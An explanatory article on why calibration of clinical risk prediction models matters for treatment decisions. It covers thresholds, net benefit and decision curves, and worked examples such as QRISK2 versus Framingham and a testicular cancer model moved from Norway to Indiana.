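# Why calibrated probabilities matter when a clinical prediction model meets a new patient population

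## Predicted risk, calibration and the treatment threshold

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability that they have a condition now (a diagnostic model) or that an event will happen within a stated time (a prognostic model). Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give examples of prognostic models. Doctors in British primary care use QRISK3 to estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years, and may prescribe a statin based on the result. CRASH estimates the risk of death or severe disability at six months for people with traumatic brain injury. Whether a model is a short regression equation or a neural network, its output is a number between 0 and 1, usually shown as a percentage. Hospitals build these estimates into decision support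 software, which shows clinicians the risk and often a recommendation that depends on it.

When a patient comes to an outpatient clinic with chest pain on exertion, the clinician wants to know whether an artery supplying the heart muscle is badly narrowed, a condition called obstructive coronary artery disease. The 2024 European guidelines recommend starting with a model that uses age, sex, a symptom score and five risk factors: smoking, hypertension, diabetes, abnormal blood lipids and family history. *Great debate* (Andreotti, Thiele and colleagues, 2026) describes a 53-year-old man with constricting pain and four of these risk factors, for whom the model predicts a 17% probability of the disease. For a slightly different patient, the model might predict 15%.

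*2024 European Society of Cardiology guidelines* (Hirsch, Baur and colleagues, 2026) links a patient's predicted likelihood of having a narrowed coronary artery to the next step in testing. At 5% or below, further testing should wait, according to the European Society of Cardiology's *Key takeaways*. Above 5% and up to 15%, the likelihood counts as low, and the clinician should consider a calcium score, a measure of calcium in the coronary arteries that can move the patient down to "very low". Above 15% and up to 50%, it counts as moderate, and stress imaging of the heart becomes an appropriate test alongside CT angiography, a scan of the arteries. A patient at 15% and a patient at 16% may therefore get different referrals, which makes sense only if about 15 in 100 of the patients given a 15% risk actually have a narrowed artery.

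### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

A model can rank patients well and still predict the wrong risks. The ability to rank patients is called discrimination, and it is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Across all pairs of one patient with the disease and one without it, the AUROC is the share in which the patient with the disease received the higher predicted risk. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1; the chest-pain model scores about 0.75. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients given a risk of 10% have the outcome.

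A model can lose its calibration without any change in its AUROC. Suppose a programming error doubles the odds of every prediction from a well-calibrated model. (The odds of a probability p are p divided by 1 − p, so a risk of 20% has odds of 1 to 4.) A risk of 5% becomes 9.5%, 15% becomes 26%, and 50% becomes 67%. The AUROC stays the same because the patients are still ranked in the same order, but every displayed risk is now too high. The chest-pain patient whose risk was 15% is now in the moderate band, although his arteries have not changed.

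A model can also be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing patients who are ill from those who are not. If it gives every patient the average risk of the whole group, its predictions match the observed frequency exactly, but its AUROC is 0.5.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a comparison of two British heart risk models in 2 million patients. The AUROC was 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for the NICE version of the older Framingham model, so Framingham ranked patients slightly better. But QRISK2 was well calibrated, while Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional cut-off of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and Framingham would select 206. A researcher who looked only at the AUROC would have seen no important difference between the models. The same paper cites systematic reviews that found researchers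 assess calibration far less often than discrimination.

### Where the threshold comes from

In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer used a short decision analysis to explain why a clinician should act at one predicted risk rather than another, such as 20% rather than 10%. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) retraces their analysis step by step.

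A patient has a disease with probability p, no further test is available, and the clinician must treat or not treat. Let B, the benefit, be how much better off a patient with the disease is when treated than when untreated. Let H, the harm, be how much worse off a patient without the disease is when treated than when left alone. Treatment brings B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile when

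p × B > (1 − p) × H.

The decision threshold t is the probability at which the two sides are equal. Setting p = t and rearranging gives

t / (1 − t) = H / B, or equivalently t = 1 / (1 + B/H).

The odds of the threshold equal the ratio of the harm of treating a patient unnecessarily to the benefit of treating one who needs it. A threshold of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, so a clinician who uses it accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. At 20%, the limit is four. The same reasoning can be used to infer a person's values from their choice of threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more and refuse it below that, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

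Thresholds therefore differ widely between decisions, as they should. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023) notes that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. When a test is available, there are two thresholds instead of one. Pauker and Kassirer derived them in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980): below the "testing" threshold the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing, and in between the doctor should test and let the result decide. The 5% line in the chest-pain guideline serves as a testing threshold.

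The derivation has a known weak spot, and it concerns exactly the prognostic models that clinicians use most. It assumes that the probability of disease and the consequences of disease are separate quantities. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this fails when the "disease" is the very event that treatment should prevent, such as another blood clot in someone who has already had one. The event then enters the calculation twice, once as a probability and once as a loss. Their repair is to take the underlying condition as certain and to put the threshold on the risk of the event without treatment, which gives

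threshold = harm of treatment / relative risk reduction.

In an invented example, a drug prevents 80% of clots and causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients. For a patient who minds a bleed as much as a clot, treatment is worthwhile if their risk of a clot without it is above 2.5%. For a patient who minds a bleed twice as much as a clot, the threshold is 5%. The formula is new, but the threshold is still compared with a probability.

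Djulbegovic and colleagues also concede that clinicians have not widely adopted the model, because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from those at which doctors act. They add that guidelines for repeat clots grade a five-year risk above 30% as high and one of 3% or less as low, and that it is unclear how these figures were calculated. So some cut-offs in use may not come from a careful weighing of B and H, though each still implies a relative weight for the two.

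The p in the inequality is the actual probability of disease among patients like this one, so a predicted risk can stand in for p only if it is itself a correct probability. Suppose a clinician uses the earlier model, which doubles the odds of disease, and treats at a displayed risk of 10%. The true risk at that point is 5.3%, or odds of 1 to 18. The clinician is willing to treat nine patients wrongly for each one treated rightly, but is unknowingly accepting eighteen at this threshold.

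### Four levels of calibration

In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) sorted the possible meanings of "the predicted risks are correct" into four increasingly strict levels.

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the event rate, the share of the group that has or develops the outcome. Even a model that gives a 30% risk to patients with the outcome and 10% to those without it can meet this condition. Weak calibration also requires that the risks be neither too extreme (too close to 0 and 1) nor too moderate (too close to the average). Moderate calibration, which is what most people mean by "calibration", requires predicted risks to match event rates at every level, so that one in four patients with a predicted risk of 25% has the outcome. Strong calibration requires this match for each combination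 of predictor values.

An example shows the difference between moderate and strong calibration. Suppose a model includes smoking as a predictor and gives a risk of 10% to 100 smokers and 100 non-smokers. Fifteen of the smokers and five of the non-smokers have the disease. The frequency among all 200 is 10%, so the model is moderately calibrated at that value. It is not strongly calibrated, because it underestimates the risk for smokers and overestimates it for non-smokers. If the model did not include smoking, the same figures would not count against strong calibration, because researchers judge it relative to the predictors in the model.

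Strong calibration is ideal for talking to patients about their own risk, but Van Calster and colleagues called it utopian, with good reason. The true relation between predictors and disease may not have the form of any model a statistician would fit, and with continuous measurements such as age or blood pressure, nobody can model every nonlinear effect and interaction correctly. Measurement error also varies between settings. Even a model of the correct form can be miscalibrated when it is fitted to few patients. In one simulation, they fitted such a model to 100 patients and tested it on 10,000 new patients from the same population. The average predicted risk was 55%, compared with an event rate of 49%, and the predicted risks were too extreme.

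Strong calibration also cannot be verified in practice, because that would require comparing predicted risk with observed frequency for every combination of predictor values. Four predictors with three values each make 81 combinations. In a test set of 100 patients, many combinations contained only one person, so their observed frequency could only be 0% or 100%. With 10,000 patients for fitting and another 10,000 for testing, the observed frequencies still scattered around the line of perfect calibration. The match became nearly perfect only with 10 million patients for each.

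Moderate calibration is enough for a threshold decision. Van Calster and colleagues proved that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model are never worse, on average, than treating everyone or treating no one. The measure is net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives weighted by the odds of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10%, so that nine wrong treatments cancel one right one. Among 100 patients with a predicted risk of 15%, 15 have the disease, because the model is moderately calibrated. Treating all 100 gives a surplus of 15 − 85/9, or 5.6. Treating 100 patients with a predicted risk of 5% would give 5 − 95/9, a deficit of 5.6. In general the surplus per patient is (x − t)/(1 − t), where x is the predicted risk and t is the threshold. This is positive above the threshold and negative below it, so treating everyone would add groups with a deficit,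 and treating no one would give up the groups with a surplus.

A moderately calibrated model does not make patients worse off than a blanket policy would, but it may achieve less benefit than a better model. In the smoking example, with the same 10% threshold, the model cannot distinguish smokers from non-smokers, and treating all 200 people gives a surplus of zero. A model that separated the two groups would lead the clinician to treat only the smokers, for a surplus of 5.6. Moderately calibrated models also achieved less benefit than the true model in the simulations. Weak calibration does not guarantee that patients will be no worse off than under a blanket policy, which is why Van Calster and colleagues set moderate calibration as the target for developers and testers.

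### Reading the curve and its summary numbers

To check moderate calibration, a researcher runs the model on patients whose outcomes are known and draws a calibration curve, with predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. Since each patient either has the outcome or does not, the researcher estimates the frequency by grouping patients by predicted risk, often into tenths, or by fitting a smooth line through the whole set. The curve of a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The model overestimates risk where the curve is below the diagonal and underestimates it where the curve is above. A curve can be above the diagonal at low risks and below it at high ones, and the part near the treatment threshold matters most for a decision.

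A good calibration plot also has a confidence band. Riley and colleagues show one for a model that predicts breast cancer recurrence within five years. At a predicted risk of 80%, the band runs from 78% to 100%, which is only just compatible with good calibration. At a predicted risk of 20%, the band runs from about 25% to 45%, so women given that prediction probably had a higher risk, although chance may have played some part. When there are few patients, the band is so wide that the curve shows very little.

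Researchers usually report numbers beside the curve. The O/E ratio is the number of observed events divided by the number expected, which is the sum of the predicted risks. If 1,000 chest-pain patients have an average predicted risk of 15%, the expected number with narrowed arteries is 150; if 90 turn out to have them, the ratio is 0.6. The calibration intercept expresses the same kind of error on the log-odds scale. It is the constant that, added to the log odds of every prediction, makes the expected total match the observed total. For the model with the doubled odds it is −0.69, the natural logarithm of one half. The calibration slope is the factor by which a regression of the outcome on the log odds of the predictions stretches or shrinks those log odds.

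| Number | Ideal value | Below the ideal | Above the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| O/E ratio | 1 | risks too high on average | risks too low on average |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | risks too high on average | risks too low on average |
| Calibration slope | 1 | risks too extreme | risks too moderate |

Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a coronary disease model that was developed on 5,677 patients with stable chest pain at 18 European and American centres and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The calibration intercept in Innsbruck was −1.04, which means that the predicted odds were on average nearly three times too high. A predicted risk of 50% would then correspond to an actual risk of about 26%. The calibration slope was 0.63, which means that the predictions were also too spread out. Taken by itself, this slope would turn predictions of 10% and 90% into frequencies of about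 20% and 80%. The AUROC, which was 0.69, does not measure either problem.

These summary numbers can mislead. An O/E ratio of 1 can occur when predicted risks are too high for half the patients and too low for the other half. Even a perfect intercept and slope do not ensure a good calibration curve. In one simulation from the 2016 hierarchy paper, the outcome depended on the logarithm of a blood marker, but the fitted model used the untransformed marker. The intercept and slope were perfect on the patients used for fitting, as they always are with standard regression methods, yet the flexible curve departed from the diagonal. The older Hosmer–Lemeshow test is worse, because it reduces the comparison to a single P value, which doesn't show the direction or size of the error. Van Calster and colleagues advise against using it.

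### What a risk of 10% means for one patient

A calibrated risk of 10% describes a group of patients. Riley and colleagues suggest that doctors explain a predicted risk to a patient as the number of people expected to have the outcome in a group of 100 with the same characteristics. At a risk of 10%, the patient may be one of the 10 who have the outcome or one of the 90 who do not, and neither result shows that the prediction was wrong.

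A patient belongs to endlessly many groups, and the choice of predictors determines which group's risk a model estimates. The chest-pain patient belongs to the group of men his age with his symptoms and risk factors, of whom perhaps 15% have narrowed arteries. He also belongs to the smaller group of these men with no calcium in their coronary arteries, where the figure is lower. Both figures can be perfectly calibrated. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) conclude from it, in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, that truly individual risks do not exist.

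They also measured how much predictions for one person can vary between reasonable models. They used the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, with 10% as the threshold for recommending surgery. They set aside 100 real patients from Leuven and trained 59,400 models to predict their risk, varying the type of algorithm, the definitions of the measurements, the hospital that supplied the training data (Leuven, Rome or Malmö) and the random sample drawn. When only the sample varied, and each model learned from 10,000 patients, the middle 95% of predictions for a given patient spanned 4 percentage points on average. When everything varied, the average span was 39 points, and for one patient it was 99. On average, 11% of the models put a patient on the opposite side of the threshold from the majority. Yet the mean AUROC was 0.92 to 0.93, and calibration in the group as a whole was about the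 same as when only the sample varied.

That spread is startlingly large, but not all of it is due to the reference class problem. The models all started from the same six predictors, so much of the disagreement is about the same kind of patient and reflects how far real models are from strong calibration. Training on data from Rome and Malmö presumably added some ordinary miscalibration for patients in Leuven. The outcome was also common, at 37%, which according to the paper makes for wider ranges than a rare outcome would.

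They do not think doctors should therefore give up on prediction models. If acting on a model leaves patients better off on average, that justifies using it, even when an equally good model would sort some of the same patients differently. This seems right, and it follows from the proof about moderate calibration, which concerns only groups. It is also a reason to avoid false precision in the consulting room. For a hypothetical 54-year-old whose predicted risk is 59%, CRASH displays an interval of 48% to 69%. Riley and colleagues want other models to supply intervals too, though they would not always show them to the patient. But such an interval covers only sampling variation, which was the smallest part of the spread in the ovarian study.

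A disagreement between risk estimates matters less when both are close to the treatment threshold. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a risk of 5% or more. The fitted equation gives him a risk of 5.1%, but averaging over the uncertainty in the equation gives 4.7%, which changes the recommendation from biopsy to no biopsy. He has little to lose either way, because the expected benefit and harm of a biopsy are equal at the threshold and nearly equal close to it. An error that moves a patient from 5% to 26% matters much more.

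## How miscalibrated risks lead to wrong treatment decisions

A wrong risk estimate changes a patient's care only when the estimate and the real frequency among such patients fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold. Suppose a model shows 26% for people of whom 15% have the disease. At a threshold of 10% or 40%, the clinician makes the same decision as with an accurate model. At 20%, the clinician treats people who can expect more harm than benefit from treatment. If the model instead underestimates the risk enough to cross the threshold, the clinician sends home patients who needed treatment. A miscalibrated model makes some of these mistakes alongside many errors that don't affect treatment, so the practical question is whether patients as a group would have done better without it.

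### Net benefit and the two default policies

Net benefit puts right and wrong treatments on one scale. At a threshold t, the model flags every patient whose predicted risk is t or higher. Let TP be the number of flagged patients who have the outcome, FP the number who do not, and n the number of patients in all. Then

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t).

The weight t/(1 − t) is Pauker and Kassirer's ratio of harm to benefit, which is 0.25 at a threshold of 20%. Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so a net benefit of 0.02 is equivalent to treating two patients with the outcome in every 100 and nobody else.

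A clinic without a model can still treat everyone or treat no one. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0. At a treatment threshold of t, treating everyone has a net benefit of (event rate − t)/(1 − t), which is positive when t is below the event rate and negative when t is above it. A model should therefore be compared with treating everyone at thresholds below the event rate, and with treating no one at thresholds above it. Researchers usually plot the net benefit of all three options against the threshold in a decision curve.

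A decision curve can show that a model does worse than a default without showing why. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, explains it by rearranging the formula. Let s be the share of patients flagged and e the event rate among them, also known as the positive predictive value (PPV). Then TP/n is s × e, and FP/n is s × (1 − e). Substituting both and collecting terms gives

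net benefit = s/(1 − t) × (e − t).

The first factor is always positive, so the sign depends on e − t. A model beats treat-none only if the event rate among flagged patients is above the threshold. Similar algebra for the unflagged patients, whose event rate is u, gives the model's lead over treat-all:

lead over treat-all = (1 − s)/(1 − t) × (t − u).

The model does better than treating everyone only if the event rate among unflagged patients is below the treatment threshold, t. This condition and the corresponding one for flagged patients, whose event rate must be above t, are together weaker than moderate calibration, so a model with a poor calibration curve can still meet both.

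In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have the outcome and the treatment threshold is 20%. A model that overestimates risk flags 400 patients, including 72 with the outcome. That is an event rate of 18%, just under the threshold, and net benefit is 0.072 − 0.328 × 0.25 = −0.010, so the clinic would do better to treat nobody. Recalibrating the model adjusts its risks with local data but keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. The recalibrated model flags 120 patients, of whom 42 (35%) have the outcome, and net benefit is 0.042 − 0.078 × 0.25 = +0.0225. The whole difference comes from 280 patients in the middle of the ranking whom only the first version flags, of whom 30 (11%) have the outcome.

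Underestimating risk causes harm when the treatment threshold is low. Suppose the same 1,000 patients are candidates for a cheap and safe drug with a threshold of 5%, and a model that underestimates risk flags only the top 120. The other 880 go untreated, although 58 of them (6.6%) have the outcome, a rate above the threshold. The model's net benefit is 0.038, compared with 0.053 for treating everyone.

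Chance affects these results too. In the first example, 72 events among 400 patients are compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 22%, so 1,000 patients are too few to show that the model is worse than treating nobody. Hoessly recommends confidence bands on decision curves for this reason. Overestimation makes a negative net benefit more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and a well-calibrated model can also have one by chance.

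The conditions also apply only to the group as a whole. In the earlier smoking example, a clinician using an 8% threshold would treat all 200 people. Treating everyone is better than treating no one for the group overall, but not for the non-smokers, whose event rate is 5%.

Hoessly's result means that when a model does worse than a default, the cause is miscalibration at that threshold. A statistician can often correct this without building a new model. Poor discrimination is harder to fix because it usually requires better predictors.

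### Which errors do harm at which thresholds

In *Calibration of risk prediction models* (2015), Van Calster and Vickers used simulated patients to find out when miscalibration makes using a model worse than having none. They called a model clinically harmful at a given threshold if its net benefit was lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one. They calculated this harm from simulations and did not observe it in real patients.

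Each simulation had 500,000 patients and a single predictor. The predictor followed a standard normal distribution among patients without the outcome, and had the same spread but a higher mean among patients with it. The gap between the means set the AUROC, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.998. The event rate was 1%, 20% or 70%. Each patient's true risk could be calculated exactly because the distributions were known, and these risks were then deliberately miscalibrated. Shifting the calibration intercept by up to 2 in either direction made all risks too high or too low. Setting the calibration slope between 0.25 and 2 made them too extreme or too moderate. Neither change affects how patients are ranked, so any loss of net benefit came from miscalibration alone.

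The design is simple enough to work through by hand. The table gives the resulting net benefit at an event rate of 20% and an AUROC of 0.76, with an intercept of −1 or +1, which makes the predicted odds 2.7 times too high or too low.

| Threshold | Better default | Calibrated model | Risks too high | Risks too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 (treat-all) | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.103 |
| 20% | 0 (both) | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
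| 40% | 0 (treat-none) | 0.026 | −0.029 | 0.010 |

Miscalibration makes the model less useful in every row, but it is harmful only when the model underestimates risk at a threshold of 10% or overestimates it at 40%. Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern across their simulations, where overestimation was sometimes harmful at thresholds above the event rate and underestimation was sometimes harmful at thresholds below it.

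Hoessly's conditions explain the pattern. When the threshold is above the event rate, the model has to beat treat-none, and overestimation adds low-risk patients to the flagged group until its event rate drops below the threshold. When the threshold is below the event rate, the model has to beat treat-all, and underestimation leaves too many high-risk patients in the unflagged group. Overestimation does less harm at a low threshold because it only pushes the model towards treating everyone, which is already a good policy there. When the threshold equals the event rate, both defaults have zero net benefit and a calibrated model has its largest advantage over them, so a fairly serious distortion still leaves some benefit.

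When predicted risks are too extreme, low risks are too low and high risks too high, and the simulated models with this fault did harm at thresholds above and below the event rate. Simulated models whose risks were too moderate never did harm. Suppose a model squeezes every risk towards the average, and the treatment threshold is 40%, well above the event rate. A patient whose predicted risk still reaches 40% has an even higher true risk, so the flagged group easily passes Hoessly's test. The model fails to flag many patients who need treatment, and with enough squeezing it matches the better default by flagging nobody at high thresholds and everybody at low ones.

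Complex models built on few patients often overfit, meaning they learn the random noise in their data, and this makes their predicted risks too extreme. Risks that are too moderate lose some of the model's benefit, but risks that are too extreme can leave patients worse off than treating everyone or treating no one would.

In the simulations, miscalibration did less harm when the model discriminated well, presumably because such a model places few patients near the threshold. But better discrimination did not always make up for worse calibration. Van Calster and Vickers also added a second marker to a well-calibrated model, which raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.79. When they miscalibrated the extended model, the gain in net benefit shrank, and at some thresholds the extended model did worse than the original. Such miscalibration could easily occur in practice, for example if two laboratories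 report values of the new marker that are 20% apart for the same patient.

### A testicular cancer model moves from Norway to Indiana

Van Calster and Vickers followed the simulations with a study of real patients. Surgeons commonly remove lymph nodes at the back of the abdomen after chemotherapy for metastatic testicular cancer, because the nodes may still contain cancer cells or a teratoma. If only benign tissue is left, the operation does not help the patient. Van Calster and Vickers used data from 150 patients at the Norwegian Radium Hospital to build a model that predicts benign tissue from five variables, including the size of the remaining mass and two blood markers. They then tested it on 315 patients from Indiana University Medical Center. Benign tissue was present in 52% of the Norwegian patients and 27% of the Indiana patients.

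The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, which many developers would accept. The calibration slope was 0.53, so the predictions were much too extreme. Using the model was worse than treating everyone at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than treating no one at thresholds between 65% and 90%.

Because the model predicts benign tissue, a flagged patient is one who might avoid the operation, and "treat-none" means operating on everyone. The upper range is the one that matters to a surgeon, who would want to be fairly sure before leaving the nodes in place because a mistake may leave cancer behind. At a threshold of 80%, one such mistake cancels the benefit of four avoided operations. Hoessly's condition implies that fewer than 80% of the Indiana patients given at least an 80% chance of benign tissue actually had it. A surgeon who followed the model at that threshold would have done worse than one who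 operated on everyone.

After Van Calster and Vickers corrected the risks with the Indiana calibration curve, using the model no longer had a lower net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one. They estimated the curve and tested the correction on the same 315 patients, so the result is somewhat optimistic.

Two published calculators gave miscalibrated risks in the same cohort of men referred for a prostate biopsy, about 41% of whom had cancer. The Sunnybrook model underestimated risk and was harmful over a range of thresholds below 41%. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial model overestimated risk and was harmful over a range of thresholds above 41%.

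### QRISK2 and Framingham

The comparison of QRISK2 with the NICE version of Framingham is the best-known example of a calibration error that changes who gets treatment. *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom* (Collins and Altman, 2012) compared the two models using patient records from 364 general practices. Van Calster and colleagues quote AUROCs from it of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham, but the first is for men and the second is for women. In the original tables, the AUROCs for men are 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.750 for Framingham, and those for women are 0.802 and 0.776. QRISK2 therefore ranked patients slightly better than Framingham in both sexes.

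Framingham and QRISK2 differed by only about 0.02 in AUROC, but their calibration differed greatly. Framingham overestimated men's ten-year risk by about 5 percentage points at every age from 35 to 74. At the 20% cut-off, it flagged 206 of every 1,000 men, of whom 27 had a cardiovascular event during follow-up. QRISK2 flagged 110, of whom 18 had an event. These counts are not ten-year risks, because half the patients were followed for less than six years.

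Using a method that allows for incomplete follow-up, Collins and Altman calculated that QRISK2 at a 20% threshold would find five more cases per 1,000 men than Framingham, without any increase in unnecessary treatment. Framingham had no clinical benefit at that threshold in either sex. Van Calster and Vickers class it as harmful at thresholds of about 20% and higher. This is consistent with their simulations, because the model overestimated risk and these thresholds were well above the ten-year event rate, which was about 9% in men and 7% in women.

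The 2008 paper that introduced QRISK2, *Predicting cardiovascular risk in England and Wales*, compared it with a modified Framingham score. The Framingham score classified 112,156 patients as high risk, and QRISK2 would have moved 46,094 of them, or 41%, below the 20% threshold. The observed ten-year risk among these reclassified patients was 16.6%. A 20% threshold counts four false positives as equal to one true positive, so treating 100 such patients has a net benefit of 16.6 − 83.4/4, or about −4 true positives. QRISK2 therefore correctly classified them as below the threshold.

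The loss per person was small because the group's risk was not far below the threshold. The mistake mattered because Framingham wrongly flagged so many people, most of them presumably near the threshold, where treating or not treating makes little difference to the expected result.

### When ranking is enough

Many hospitals do not act on a risk threshold. If a ward has three intensive care beds, staff may give them to the three sickest patients, which requires only a ranking of patients.

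When the number of treatments is fixed, calibration does not affect which model is better. In *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues (2011) consider a budget-holder who can pay for a set number of treatments. They compare two models by setting each cut-off so that both select the same number of people. Costs are then almost equal, and the model that ranks patients better comes out ahead, even if it is badly calibrated. In the British figures, most of the difference between QRISK2 and Framingham disappears when they flag similar numbers of men. QRISK2 with a cut-off of 15% flags 191 men per 1,000 and Framingham at 20% flags 206, and each group includes 27 men with a recorded event.

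Capacity is rarely so rigid, however. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) studied the effect of limited resources using a hypothetical model for admission to intensive care. A hard limit of three beds reduced the net benefit the model could achieve. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovered some of the loss, but each false positive then carried a higher penalty. That penalty raises the treatment threshold, and to apply a threshold, staff need to know each patient's risk as well as how they rank against other patients. Staff also need to know the risk when beds are free, to decide whether the next patient would benefit from one.

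Ranking patients by predicted risk also fails when they come from places with different calibration errors. Suppose two hospitals share one bed and give it to the patient with the higher predicted risk. The first hospital's model doubles the odds of every prediction, while the second's is accurate. A patient at the first hospital with a true risk of 15% gets a prediction of 26%, and so gets the bed ahead of a patient at the second whose true risk is 20%. This can happen even if each model has an excellent AUROC among its own hospital's patients.

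### Moving the cut-off

A clinic could also keep the miscalibrated risks and change its treatment threshold. If it knows that its software doubles the odds, it can treat at a displayed risk of 33% instead of 20%. This flags the same patients as a recalibrated model would at 20%.

Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, define recalibration as any adjustment that keeps patients in the same order. Applying a threshold to the recalibrated score therefore gives the same net benefit as applying some cut-off to the original score. They also prove that, when the true event rate rises with the score, the score has the highest net benefit that any recalibration could achieve if and only if it is calibrated at the threshold. Errors elsewhere on the scale do not affect that decision.

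For a single decision, moving the cut-off works as well as recalibrating if the distortion preserves the order of patients' risks. But it saves little work, because the clinic needs the same local outcome data to measure the distortion. Each shifted cut-off is also right for only one threshold. If the model doubles every patient's odds, a threshold of 10% becomes 18%, 20% becomes 33%, and 50% becomes 67%. A hospital that uses one risk for several decisions needs a conversion for each, and a patient with a personal threshold, like the man considering a prostate biopsy, would have to do the conversion alone.

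Using a hidden cut-off to guide treatment also doesn't correct the probability that people see. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the chance of a live birth after in vitro fertilisation, which couples use partly to decide whether to have the treatment. A strong overestimate gives them false hope. An underestimate may lead a couple who would probably have conceived anyway to have treatment, which exposes the woman to side effects such as ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome.

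A single new cut-off also cannot correct errors that differ between groups of patients. Framingham overestimated men's risk by a nearly constant amount, so a cut-off of about 25% might have worked for men. In women, the predicted risk rose in a straight line with age while the observed risk followed a curve, so the error varied with age. A man and a woman with the same predicted risk could also have quite different true risks.

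All of these calculations assume that the threshold is right. Rapsomaniki and colleagues describe a case in which a drug is so cheap and effective that almost everyone should take it, but the guideline sets a high threshold. A model that overestimates risk then looks better than an accurate one because it gets more people treated. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, if the sensible threshold is 5% but the guideline sets it at 20%, the overestimating model flags 400 people for a net benefit of 0.055, while the recalibrated model flags 120 for a net benefit of 0.038.

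If a model overestimates risk and the treatment threshold is too high, the two errors can cancel, and correcting only the model would then make patients worse off. This could happen in practice, because Djulbegovic and colleagues found it unclear how some thresholds in use were calculated. It is sensible to correct the threshold as well, since the errors cancel only by luck and the size of the calibration error will differ at the next hospital.

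### Calibrated risks that hardly vary

A calibrated model may still not improve treatment decisions. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied patients at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. The predicted risk that the cancer would return within five years was used to decide whether to add chemotherapy. When a model built on patients from Graz in Austria was applied to patients from the Cleveland Clinic, its calibration curve was close to the diagonal, but its decision curve showed largely the same net benefit as giving every patient chemotherapy.

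The reason is that nearly all of the model's predictions fell between about 20% and 45%. At any threshold below 20% it flagged nearly everyone, and above 45% it flagged almost no one. It could affect decisions mainly at thresholds in between, where it had little ability to tell patients apart. By contrast, models built in Yokohama and Rotterdam gave patients at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore risks from about 30% to 90%, and they did better than flagging everyone or no one over a useful range of thresholds.

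The Cleveland example is less clear-cut than Bertsimas and colleagues present it. About 46% of the Cleveland patients had a recurrence or died within five years, so predictions that stop at around 45% must be too low on average. Mild underestimation may explain some of the overlap with treat-all. But the general point doesn't depend on this case. If a model gives every patient the average risk, its decisions always match either treat-all or treat-none, and only discrimination can make a model better than both.

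### Which losses count as harm

Van Calster and Vickers call a model harmful if it does worse than treating everyone or treating no one. Mishra and colleagues consider this definition too narrow. They would also call miscalibration harmful when a model beats both strategies but deprives patients of a large benefit that recalibration would have given them.

Suppose the overestimation in the earlier example is milder, so that the model flags 250 patients, 60 of whom have the outcome. Net benefit at the 20% threshold is then 0.060 − 0.190 × 0.25 = 0.0125. This is better than treating nobody, so the model is harmless in Van Calster and Vickers's sense. But the recalibrated version has a net benefit of 0.0225, a difference equivalent to ten more true positives per 1,000 patients.

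Mishra and colleagues applied an American calculator of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which has a treatment threshold of 7.5%, to 538 Black men in a long-running cohort study. The average predicted risk was 12.5%, but the event rate was 7.1%. They divided net benefit by the event rate, so that a perfect model scores 1. The calculator scored 0.175, which was better than treating everyone or treating no one, and they estimated that the best possible recalibration would score 0.362. With so few men, both scores are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first score runs from −0.08 to 0.43, so the calculator may not have been better than those two defaults. An estimated maximum like the second score tends to be too high, because it picks out the best result in the data.

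The narrow definition is useful for deciding whether to switch a model off. If a model is worse than treating everyone or treating no one, the clinic should stop using it immediately, even if nobody has time to repair it. For a clinic that can recalibrate, though, Mishra and colleagues make the stronger argument, because the model should then be compared with a corrected version of itself rather than with those default policies. Hoessly similarly argues that a clinic already using an established model should compare a new one with that model, not with treating everyone or no one.

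The wider comparison also needs less data. In the first example, the flagged group's event rate of 18% was too close to the 20% threshold for 1,000 patients to show that the model was worse than treating nobody. But the 280 patients flagged only because the model overestimated their risk had an event rate of 11%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. That is clearly below 20%, so the same data can show that these patients should not have been flagged.

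## Why calibration fails in a new patient population

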